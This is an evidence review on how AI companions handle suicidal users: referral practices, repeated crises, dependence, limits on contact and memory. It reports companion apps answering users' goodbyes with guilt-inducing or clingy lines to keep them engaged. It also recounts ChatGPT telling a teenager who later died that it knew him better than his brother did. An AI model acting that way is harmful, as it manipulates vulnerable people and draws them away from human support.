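When a user plainly states suicidal thoughts, chatbots nearly always refer them to other help, although some news coverage suggests otherwise. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported that chatbots spot distress well but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The article appears to be based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI.

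Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Three AI judges then marked the replies of 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

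Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the incomplete conversations, in which the model left out a step, and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered none. That works out to roughly 2% of all the crises the models fully recognised, so TIME's summary is too strong.

The scoring also favours repetition. The judges marked only the last reply, and in 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but did not repeat it at the end. Training models to do well on such a test might teach them to offer it in every message.

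A second study, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations with a simulated user who followed a script. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply.

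After that, the chatbots differed widely. Eight of the 17 usually stopped recommending help after one refusal, but in 27% of all conversations the chatbot still recommended it after the tenth. The table shows five of them. The last column gives a share of conversations, and the others give shares of the replies to refusals.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked what stood in the way | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
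|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 12.2% | 79.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped referring the user to outside help, but it rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety but almost never urged outside help again until the subject changed. Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage someone to rely on the chatbot alone.

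Replies that urged outside help rarely tried to find out why the user was refusing it. Of 8,818 such replies, 173 (2%) asked about obstacles to getting help. Nepal and colleagues point out that suicide prevention courses for the general public teach people to ask about these obstacles.

The study's simulated user gave the same ten scripted refusals in every conversation. Some included a brief reason, such as that nobody would understand, but the wording did not adapt to what the chatbot had written, so a real person might have drawn out better replies. Each conversation also started with no memory of earlier ones, so the study covers ten refusals in one sitting. A chatbot might respond differently to someone who returns on ten nights.

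### Does a referral lead to contact?

Companies do not appear to publish how many users click on a crisis line's details or how many reach a responder. The closest evidence comes from ResourceBot, an automated tool that gives fixed replies and doesn't use generative AI.

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, followed 74 US adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For two weeks, participants answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot appeared, at most once a day, and went through four steps:

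1. It checked that the person was in distress.
2. It offered services to call or text.
3. It asked what might stop the person from using them.
4. It gave information meant to correct misconceptions about that obstacle.

ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. In the 165 completed follow-up surveys, given an hour later, no one reported using a crisis service. In 46% of the surveys, people said they had not thought it would help, and in 42% they said they had handled the problem alone.

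The result is not as bad as it looks, because only 35 people responded to ResourceBot, so the true share who would use a service could still be as high as about one in ten. The threshold for triggering ResourceBot was also low, and someone who rates their intent at 2 out of 10 may reasonably decide not to call. But people gave similar answers when they had rated their intent higher.

An earlier trial of the same approach found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because many of their participants were already familiar with crisis lines and expected little from them. The 25 who had called one rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. Correcting misconceptions is unlikely to persuade someone whose low opinion of crisis lines comes from experience.

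The study also shows why clicks are a poor measure of contact. The app included a list of crisis services that participants could open at any time, and on 199 occasions they selected a service to read about. In the daily surveys, they reported using a crisis resource three times, and only one of those was definitely a call to a crisis line. Some of the views probably came from curiosity about a new app, but a company that counted views as successful referrals would badly overestimate how often users contacted a service.

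A survey of chatbot users supports the same conclusion. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) analysed 230 Reddit posts about using AI during mental distress and used the themes to write a questionnaire for 202 US adults from a paid research panel. In the past year, all of them had used a chatbot for emotional support and had experienced at least one of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or a diagnosed mental health condition. About half had had suicidal thoughts.

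Nearly nine in ten respondents said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support. Those who got this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), though the interval is wide enough to include a useful effect. But suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting someone the respondent trusted (odds ratio 2.0).

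This suggests that a specific, familiar person may be easier to approach than a service, but it doesn't prove that chatbots should recommend friends instead of professionals. Participants were recalling a year of conversations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has just mentioned a good one.

### What do people at risk want?

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act. Acknowledging what the user had said and then showing standard crisis resources ranked highest, above showing the resources immediately.

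People were divided on connecting the user to a human straight away, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. A company that looked only at the average rank would miss that this option suits some users very well and puts others off.

People closer to the danger were less keen on being sent elsewhere. The researchers compared how highly each person ranked the three responses that offered resources or a human with the three that continued the conversation. The possible scores run from −3 to +3, and a positive score favours resources or a human. The average was:

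- +1.30 for people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year;
- +0.54 for people who had had them;
- +0.07 for people with two or more signs of high risk.

Even the last group was balanced, so its members did not reject referral. They were also ranking replies to an imagined user, and people don't always prefer what keeps them safe. Still, a policy designed around the preferences of people who have never been suicidal would be least suited to the people who need it.

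Their reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain this. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), while 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if she went into hospital, which giving her a phone number would not resolve.

### Should it refer every time?

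The best reason for referring every time is that an AI companion can misjudge the danger. It cannot see the person, and someone who sounds the same as last night may have made a plan since. In Scale AI's tests, models did not respond noticeably better as a user moved from thinking about suicide to planning or acting on it. Showing a crisis line number adds only one line to a reply, and omitting it when the user is in danger could lead to their death. However, a rule to refer after every disclosure does not help when the AI fails to notice one, as the weakest model in those tests often did.

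Other people can also protect a user in ways that an AI companion cannot, such as by visiting, staying the night or noticing that the user has stopped eating. But they can act only on what they know, and Sophie Rottenberg had not told her therapist how serious her condition was.

Many clinicians favour referral for similar reasons. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. The professionals generally supported referral to human care, even though they knew users might take it badly. One user had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right, though he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

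Finally, many companies have a legal duty to refer users to other help. The referral need not end the conversation or use the same words each time, so companies can give a better response than a fixed message.

The objections apply mainly to fixed messages and refusals. The first is that people can take these as rejection. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that a bare crisis number could make people feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal, meant to prevent physical harm, can cause psychological harm that makes physical harm more likely, but it does not test this theory. A refusal also doesn't guarantee that the user will turn to a person. One of Tang's interviewees switched from ChatGPT to Gemini instead.

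People also get used to a message that never changes, and may have stopped reading it by the time they need it. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens with crisis referrals from AI companions, although a company could do so from its own records.

The third objection is that the message doesn't remove the original obstacle. Most of the frequent callers already see doctors or other professionals. This suggests that another list of services may add nothing for similar users of AI companions. The survey by Varadarajan's team supports this, since 71% of participants were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. One of Tang's interviewees found advice to see a doctor "infantilizing", because he obviously knew he could. Another avoided the 988 Lifeline because it had once checked her location, and she feared a call could bring the police to her door.

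Some users may be unable to call a crisis line because it has restricted calls from their number. There seems to be no research on how many AI users are in this position, but an AI companion can ask whether the person can use the service before recommending it again.

On these arguments, an AI companion should give the number often but rarely alone. It should make a full referral after a first disclosure, when the danger seems greater than before, and whenever the user asks. If someone may act soon, emergency help comes first. At other times, one line with the number is enough, and the rest of the reply can deal with what is stopping the person from getting help. Refusing to continue is the hardest of the four acts to justify, because it removes one source of support without offering another. An AI companion can decline to give dangerous information and still keep talking to the person.

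### Preparing for contact and making the connection

Ajmani and colleagues see AI as a bridge to other people, and argue that a responsible AI should leave users better prepared to take a positive step. It could help someone choose a person they feel safe with, write a short message, ask when that person is free, or rehearse a difficult sentence. A clinician in Tang's study suggested asking which of two services the user would be more likely to try, because choosing can remind people that they have some control.

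Some apps lack basic tools for directing users to other help. According to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, which compared several apps, Wysa let users list supportive people but stored no phone numbers, while Replika had neither a safety plan nor a place for emergency contacts. Someone in distress would have to leave the app to look for a number, and might give up before finding it.

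A warm handoff requires the least effort from the user. The closest example comes from the trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health treatment. According to Crisis Now, a high-risk message brought up a flashing button that could connect the user directly to a crisis line or emergency services. The user could keep talking to the chatbot while a staff member called or texted them to assess the risk.

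There seem to be no published results on whether such handoffs by AI work better than showing the user a phone number. Handoffs would also be difficult to provide on a large scale. A trial has a limited number of participants and its own staff, but a general chatbot would need agreements with crisis lines in many countries, and those lines would need enough responders to take the extra calls.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature leaves the user and the contact to find each other, so it is not quite a warm handoff. Chatterjee (2026) went looking for the feature, and the setup seemed likely to be hard for someone in crisis (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). It would make more sense to offer the feature when the user is calm.

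Because people are so sharply divided over immediate human contact, an AI companion should normally offer a handoff and explain who will answer, what they will be told, and whether they might send the police. With the user's permission, it could also pass on a short summary. Frequent callers to Lifeline Australia disliked retelling their stories each time, and AI users may feel the same.

### The tenth referral

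Dana, a hypothetical user, tells her AI companion at one in the morning that she is thinking about suicide again. The companion has given her the same crisis line number on nine earlier nights and has kept a record of this with her permission. It first asks whether tonight is different and whether she might act on the thoughts. She says tonight is the same as usual and she is not going to do anything.

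The AI companion then writes: "I've given you that number nine times. What happened when you tried it?" Dana replies that she used to ring most nights, until a recording told her she had reached a limit. She sees a therapist on Thursdays but has never mentioned suicide, because she is afraid of being sent to hospital.

The AI companion names a text service that Dana can use tonight, because giving her the same number a tenth time would have sent her back to the recording. It also gives her the emergency number in case anything changes. It can't promise how her therapist will react, but it suggests that she could begin by asking when a therapist would have to send someone to hospital. Together they turn this into a two-line message, which Dana decides to send in the morning.

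The next evening, the AI companion asks how it went. One of Tang's clinicians proposed a similar check, in which the AI would ask users whom they had called and, if they had called nobody, tell them to pause and call someone now. She thought it would work because people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. That reluctance could backfire, since a user who feels guilty may lie or stop mentioning suicide. If Dana hasn't sent the message, the companion would do better to ask what got in the way and whether a smaller step would be easier.

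The approach has weaknesses. Dana might play down the danger, so the reply still includes somewhere to turn that night. The approach also depends on memory, so the companion would have to ask users who have switched memory off whether they had tried a crisis line before. ResourceBot also asked about obstacles, with no reported use of crisis services. But it answered with prepared information, as if each obstacle were a misunderstanding. Dana's first obstacle is real, and she can only settle the second by talking to her therapist.

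A company could test this by randomly giving returning users either the standard referral or a question about their earlier referrals, with emergency help available to both groups. A week later, it would ask users whether they had contacted anyone, whether that person now knew about their suicidal thoughts, and whether the contact had helped.

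## Should an AI companion limit contact to prevent dependence?

An AI companion should probably never refuse a crisis conversation because the user has already had too many. Most of the reasons crisis lines give for limiting contact apply only weakly to software, and some users were badly distressed when companies suddenly changed or withdrew their companions. Companies have safer ways to discourage dependence, starting with letting people leave when they say goodbye.

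### Do the crisis lines' reasons apply?

The most common reason for limiting calls is scarce capacity, which is mostly not a problem for a chatbot because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. Computing costs money, so companies cap free use, but they could exempt crisis conversations, which are a small share of the total. Human reviewers are still scarce, so one user's nightly alerts could delay the review of another user's.

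Protecting those reviewers doesn't justify restricting users, because a company can instead hire more reviewers, rotate them, or group one person's alerts into a single case.

The argument from scope still applies in part. An AI companion cannot examine anyone, prescribe medication or sit with them in a hospital, so it should be honest about what it can offer and help involve other people. These limits affect what the companion should do, but they are not a reason to restrict how often someone may talk to it.

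If relief makes people more likely to return, the effect may be stronger with AI companions than with crisis lines, because an AI companion replies within seconds every time, while a caller sometimes waits in a queue or reaches a tired responder. In both cases, though, the harm would come from losing other ways of coping, and nobody has shown that this usually happens.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that such limits are needed. It assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using it, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group said they had kept playing. Most people who try a companion apparently don't form a lasting habit. But participants didn't choose the chatbot themselves, so the result may not hold for people who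 seek out a companion in distress.

A limit on the number of conversations may also restrict the wrong people. Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance by how a person uses the AI, for example when use becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the person's autonomy. Someone who talks to an AI companion twice a week and to nobody else may be more likely to meet that definition than someone who talks to it every night and also sees friends.

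### When a company gains from the user's return

Crisis lines rarely earn anything from an extra call, but many companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or other purchases, so their owners may earn more when users stay longer or return more often. Shi and colleagues argue that this rewards flattery and other ways of holding users' attention.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and send a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the companion would suffer, or ignored the farewell.

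| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, was the only one of the six without paid extras. Its result shows that a companion can simply say goodbye. The audit doesn't show that the other companies intended the manipulation. A chatbot playing a clingy character may produce such lines without anyone planning them, though the effect on the user could be the same.

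Researchers asked 1,161 US adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied the companion's reply to the goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got pleas such as "I exist solely for you" stayed for 42 seconds.

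The extra time was short, and these participants had only just met the companion. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app. The most effective tactic, "one more thing", did not, so competition between apps may not eliminate it.

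*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit posts that software had classed as relevant to teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot was not real. For someone in distress, this kind of guilt could get in the way of the relationships that might help most.

A company should remove these tactics before it restricts anyone's access. The same incentive can distort a limit. A cap that disappears when the user pays for a subscription is a sales technique.

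### What happened when companions changed or disappeared

In February 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines.

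These figures count posts rather than people, and upset users had more reason to post. Many were also annoyed customers, since 321 posts mentioned refunds. The study can't show whether self-harm or suicide increased, but it suggests the change distressed some users.

About seven weeks after the change, the company let existing users return to the earlier version. To test whether such an option helps, De Freitas and Castelo's team asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that, by random assignment, either made the companion cold or changed nothing. People who imagined a cold companion expected to mourn less if they could restore the original (39 on a 100-point scale) than if they could not (51). Those who imagined no change and had no option to restore scored 8.

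OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Some users mourned GPT-4o as a friend, and one regretted not having a chance to say goodbye, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users for a time, then ended developers' access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

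In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within four weeks. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit in steps, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also gave them lists of teen forums and mental health resources. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor still feared that some might harm themselves. The professor made this prediction before the ban took effect, so it isn't evidence of what followed.

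How a relationship with a companion ends may matter as much as whether it ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about losing a companion. People who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. Those who thought they could reverse the loss often got stuck in repeated attempts to repair the companion.

That seems to conflict with the Replika experiment, in which the option to restore what was lost reduced mourning. The difference may be that the participants imagined a restoration that worked, whereas many of the Reddit users were attempting one that didn't. I infer that when a companion limits contact, users need to know exactly what will change, for how long, and how to undo it.

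A temporary cap may cause milder grief than these events did, because the user expects to find the same companion when it ends. But even a short loss of access can be dangerous if it comes on a night when the user is in crisis.

### Six options

A **hard cap** ends access after a set time or number of conversations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, paid them to comply, and blocked 36 AI web addresses in their browsers. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met people in person more often. The 14-day group was still less lonely two weeks after the block ended, but its members' emotional state did not detectably improve.

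Zhao and colleagues note that people who gave up social media in earlier trials also spent more time with others offline. Together, these results support the worry that technology replaces human company. They offer little support for capping crisis conversations, because 84% of the ChatGPT users mainly used it for productivity. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes, but a person in despair at 3 a.m. may have nobody to turn to. Those who spent more time using AI each day also didn't benefit more from stopping, which counts against time limits.

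A hard cap on contact that covers crisis conversations shuts out people who may be in danger. If the cap exempts these conversations, users may learn that mentioning suicide restores their access, which would reinforce the behaviour the company wants to avoid.

**Break reminders** let the user decide whether to stop. Several laws require them, but too infrequently to affect someone who talks for 40 minutes a night. More frequent reminders may not work either. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings about chatbot risks, cites earlier research that found people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. A reminder during a crisis could also feel dismissive.

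The user's own goodbye is a better moment for a break than one set by a timer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp analysed three sets of chat records and found that people said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A companion can give them a break at that point by wishing them good night and not asking another question.

With **scheduled check-ins**, the person talks to the companion at set times, whether or not they are in crisis, and can still use it in between. The evidence comes from crisis lines. People who completed Lifeline Australia's scheduled calls mostly felt cared for and called less afterwards, although there was no comparison group. It is unknown whether scheduled conversations with software would have the same effect, since part of the value may come from a person remembering to call.

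Check-ins could also become another way to bring users back. Character.AI sends people emails from new characters to draw them into more conversations, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). To avoid this, a companion should let the user choose the times and stop the check-ins if the user ignores them.

**Gradual reduction** suits someone who wants to rely less on the companion. Character.AI reduced use gradually, but it imposed this on everyone under 18 and ended with a complete cutoff. A reduction agreed with the user would go at their pace and pause if they got worse. In the Reddit posts about age limits, users who had lost a way of coping asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. A trial break might also help. Two weeks after Zhao's experiment, the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the others, although the ChatGPT records some of them shared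 showed no clear difference.

A companion could adopt a **less intimate manner** instead of limiting how much time users spend with it. The testimony of the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, offers a case for this. As Shi and colleagues recount, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. A companion should never present itself as closer to someone than their family.

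But sudden coldness can hurt users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected and left. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, a more expressive voice did not make people more dependent. It would be safer for companions to stay warm but avoid claims of exclusivity and need from the first conversation.

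Shi and colleagues also propose limiting what a companion remembers from earlier emotional conversations, because memory deepens attachment. This limit would make recurring crises harder to notice unless the company kept a separate, minimal safety record.

Most adults now face no limit on contact, apart from caps on free use. This is probably harmless for the majority, who gradually stop on their own. The question is whether the company does anything for the few who don't.

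### Fourteen crisis conversations in a month

Owen, an invented user, has 14 crisis conversations with an AI companion in 30 days. Eleven begin after 11 p.m., and each lasts about 40 minutes. He has a sister he trusts, but he doesn't want to wake her. Suppose the companion's owner had one of four policies:

| Policy | What happens | Main risk | What the company's figures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 crisis conversations a month | The companion refuses the last four | Owen is alone on a bad night, or switches to another app | 29% fewer crisis conversations |
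| Reminder every three hours | He never sees one | Nothing changes | No change |
| Agreed check-ins at 8 p.m., twice a week for four weeks | He has eight planned conversations and can still talk at night | The check-ins add to his use and replace nothing | Total use may rise even if crises become rarer |
| No limit | All 14 go ahead | His sister never finds out | No change |

Although the cap on contact produces the best figures, it is probably the worst policy for Owen. He would reach the cap around the twenty-first day, and the company would count the four times it turned him away as progress, much as a crisis line does when it counts only calls.

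The check-ins seem most promising, partly because at 8 p.m. Owen is more likely to be calm and his sister is still awake, so he could end the conversation by ringing her. After four weeks, he and the companion could review how many nights had ended in crisis and whether anyone else knew about them. If the crises had become rarer, he might choose one check-in a week. If they hadn't, cutting his contact with it would make little sense, and he would need more help from people.

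Some users won't want appointments with an AI companion, just as some callers don't want scheduled calls from a crisis line. Users should be able to refuse appointments and keep the access they have.

### The case against limits, and against having none

An AI companion that limits contact may abandon people who have nobody else available, like some of those Ajmani and colleagues surveyed. Limits are based on the assumption that these users will find support elsewhere, but some will be left alone.

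Limits on adults are also paternalistic. Nobody would stop a grown woman from calling her mother every night, and a company that can't show harm from frequent conversations has little right to ration them. This objection is weaker when people have lost control of their use. One man in the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected uninstalled his companion because it was taking him away from his family, although he felt empty afterwards. Companies could let users set limits in advance, with crisis help always available. This would respect both his choice and the choice of someone who wants no limit.

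A user whose contact is limited may also move to a less careful product. Teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI described trying similar apps, though some missed a particular character, according to *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025). Other users can evade an age limit by giving a false birth date. Taken too far, this argument would excuse any company from being careful as long as a worse one existed. It supports rules that bind all companies more than it supports having no rules.

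Unlimited access is also risky, because a person can stop confiding in friends so gradually that no single night seems significant. A companion that treats each night as new will never voice the worry that a friend probably would after hearing the same despair for a year. The company that runs it may also have a financial reason not to look for this pattern.

These are good reasons to respond to a pattern of use, which a company can do without cutting users off. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated steps when several worrying behaviours recur together. Because companies may profit from heavy use, outsiders should check the results. Shi and colleagues want regulators to make the largest platforms publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with loneliness and less human contact. Such audits couldn't prove that the AI was the cause, but they could show where a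 proper trial is most needed.

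## How should an AI companion respond when the same crisis returns?

When a crisis returns, an AI companion should ask about the danger as if for the first time, but use what it knows about the person for everything else. It therefore has to notice the pattern and, with the user's permission, remember the right things. Nobody has tested this approach as a whole on real users, and most of its parts are based on research about crisis lines.

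### Recognising a pattern

Grigorash and colleagues tried to predict from people's first calls to Samaritans Ireland whether they would become "prolific" callers. One of their models looked at up to eight calls from a person's first 30 days and used four facts about them:

- how many calls there were;
- how long they lasted on average;
- how much their length varied;
- how much time passed between the first and the last.

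An algorithm turned these into 16 rules. One predicts heavy use if a caller's first calls average about 9 to 11 minutes and vary a lot in length. When rules give conflicting predictions for a caller, the more reliable ones get more weight.

The researchers tested the model on 3,604 callers who were not in its training data. It identified 1,057 of the 1,344 prolific callers (79%) and wrongly labelled 113 of the 2,260 other callers (5%) as prolific. Watching callers for four months instead of one improved the results only slightly.

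These figures overstate how well the model predicted prolific calling, because the researchers defined prolific callers by the number and length of all their calls, including the first eight. The model's input was therefore partly included in the outcome it was predicting. The model also failed to identify the very heaviest callers early. Even a version that used up to 1,024 calls per person found only five of the ten in its test group.

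The three measures that Xu and colleagues used for a Hong Kong text service would be easier to apply to AI companions. Once a company had identified the crisis conversations, it could calculate all three from their dates. The table compares three invented users with 14 crisis conversations each, including Owen, who had all of his within a month.

| User | Time from first to last | Crisis conversations | Days with one | Possible meaning |
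|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 days | 14 | 3 | One acute crisis |
| Owen | 28 days | 14 | 14 | A long crisis, or the start of a lasting pattern |
| Bea | 330 days | 14 | 14 | A crisis that keeps returning |

A simple count would treat all three alike. But Xu and colleagues sorted people after a full year, whereas an AI companion has to respond while the pattern is still forming. The first session is a poor guide to which pattern will follow. The 70 heaviest users in Hong Kong did have longer first sessions than the episodic users, with a median of 73 minutes against 46. But flagging first sessions of 76 minutes or more would have picked out about 1,500 of the 6,002 episodic users and at most about 35 of the 70 heaviest users.

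### Why most alarms would be false

The same imbalance affects any search for something rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users in a week and 0.15% of them are in crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Using invented figures, suppose also that its detector flags 95% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
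|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only one in eight users flagged by the seemingly excellent detector is in crisis. The Irish model didn't have this problem because 37% of the callers in its test were prolific. If only 1% had been prolific, about 14% of its flags would have been right.

Waiting for a second flag could solve this problem if the detector's mistakes were random. Suppose the same 1,500 people are still in crisis the next week. The detector would flag about 1,354 of them both times and wrongly flag only about 100 other people twice, so 93% of the users with two flags would be in crisis.

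But the detector is likely to repeat its mistakes with the same person. Someone who writes crime fiction, makes dark jokes or works on a psychiatric ward will probably set it off again for the same reason. If half of the wrongly flagged users set it off again, nearly 5,000 false alarms would remain, and only 21% of the users with two flags would be in crisis. Likewise, a detector that misses someone's hints about suicide on Monday may well miss them every night.

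Asking the same system several times has a similar weakness. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a test in which an AI model judged each dialogue five times for signs of unhealthy attachment, under stricter and looser rules for how many judgements had to agree. Five judgements from one model probably share many of the same errors, and an AI also wrote the 30 test dialogues.

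A second signal is more informative when it comes from a different source, such as the user's own answer. A flag should therefore normally lead to a question, not to a restriction or a message to a relative. A novelist needs only a few seconds to answer "Is this for your story, or is it about you?" Some people in danger will hide it, so a reassuring answer is evidence against a crisis but doesn't rule one out.

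### What should it remember?

An AI companion that keeps no memory between conversations has some advantages. It holds no record that could leak, and a label someone once gave the user can't affect the current conversation. It also offers the fresh start that some frequent callers valued after a bad call. But it will suggest breathing exercises again to someone they have never helped, and it cannot detect that the user has come to it in distress for the fourteenth night.

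The alternative is a short plan that the companion writes with the user, adapted from the care plans that some crisis lines keep. Owen's might say:

- My worst hours are after 11 p.m.
- Breathing exercises don't help me, but a shower and the radio sometimes do.
- My sister knows I sleep badly. She doesn't know about the suicidal thoughts.
- Ask me directly whether I might act on them.
- Don't mention any of this when I'm asking about work.

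Owen should be able to read, change or delete every line of the plan, partly because AI summaries contain mistakes. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract facts about people from their real chat histories. Human reviewers checked 244 of these facts and judged 84% faithful. At that rate, a ten-line plan would contain one or two errors, and a false note that Owen is never suicidal could mislead the companion for months. Min and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots with more personal context became more flattering.

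A plan like Owen's is sensitive because a controlling partner might read it on a shared phone, and a company might be tempted to use it for advertising. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) report in *The Agony of Opacity* that some people who use chatbots for mental health support already leave out details because they worry about privacy. A companion should ask before it saves anything, and ask again when the user is calm, because someone in despair at 1 a.m. may agree to whatever keeps the conversation going. The plan should expire unless the user renews it. If the company keeps a minimal safety record after the user deletes the plan, it must tell them.

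Pendse and colleagues also propose adapting advance directives, documents in which people who have repeated crises record how they want others to respond to the next one. Users who opted in would describe the behaviour that usually signals a crisis, the help they would want and the people they are close to. The chatbot would use this information in later conversations. It would also explain its role and limits when a conversation first turned to mental health. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that extra steps could put people off seeking support.

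An advance directive is hardest to apply when the person changes their mind. Suppose Owen agreed one afternoon that the companion could alert his sister if he said he couldn't stay safe, but at 1 a.m. he tells it not to. If the companion always respects his refusal, the directive may fail when he needs it, but if it always overrides him, he may stop confiding in it. The companion should therefore raise this conflict when they write the directive and let him choose which instruction it should follow. A reasonable default would be to respect the refusal unless his life seems to be in immediate danger.

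### What should it do in the conversation?

Five rules follow from what researchers and services have learned about frequent callers to crisis lines. The evidence is weak even there, and applying the rules to AI is an inference.

| Rule | Basis in crisis line work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the risk anew every time | Mishara and Côté recommend at least a minimal check on every call, because frequent callers are still at risk | No known study compares frequent callers' calls with and without a check |
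| Acknowledge the earlier conversations | Frequent callers to Lifeline Australia disliked retelling their stories | Callers' opinions, with no measure of whether continuity made them safer |
| Don't press suggestions the user has rejected | Half of 24 frequent callers rejected every suggestion | A small sample, and in another study advice went along with more resourcefulness |
| Ask about the person's strengths | Callers became more resourceful when responders asked about their resources | An association in 210 calls, measured only from the start of a call to its end |
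| Speak openly about the pattern | LifeLine International tells services to discuss calling patterns honestly | Expert advice that no trial has tested |

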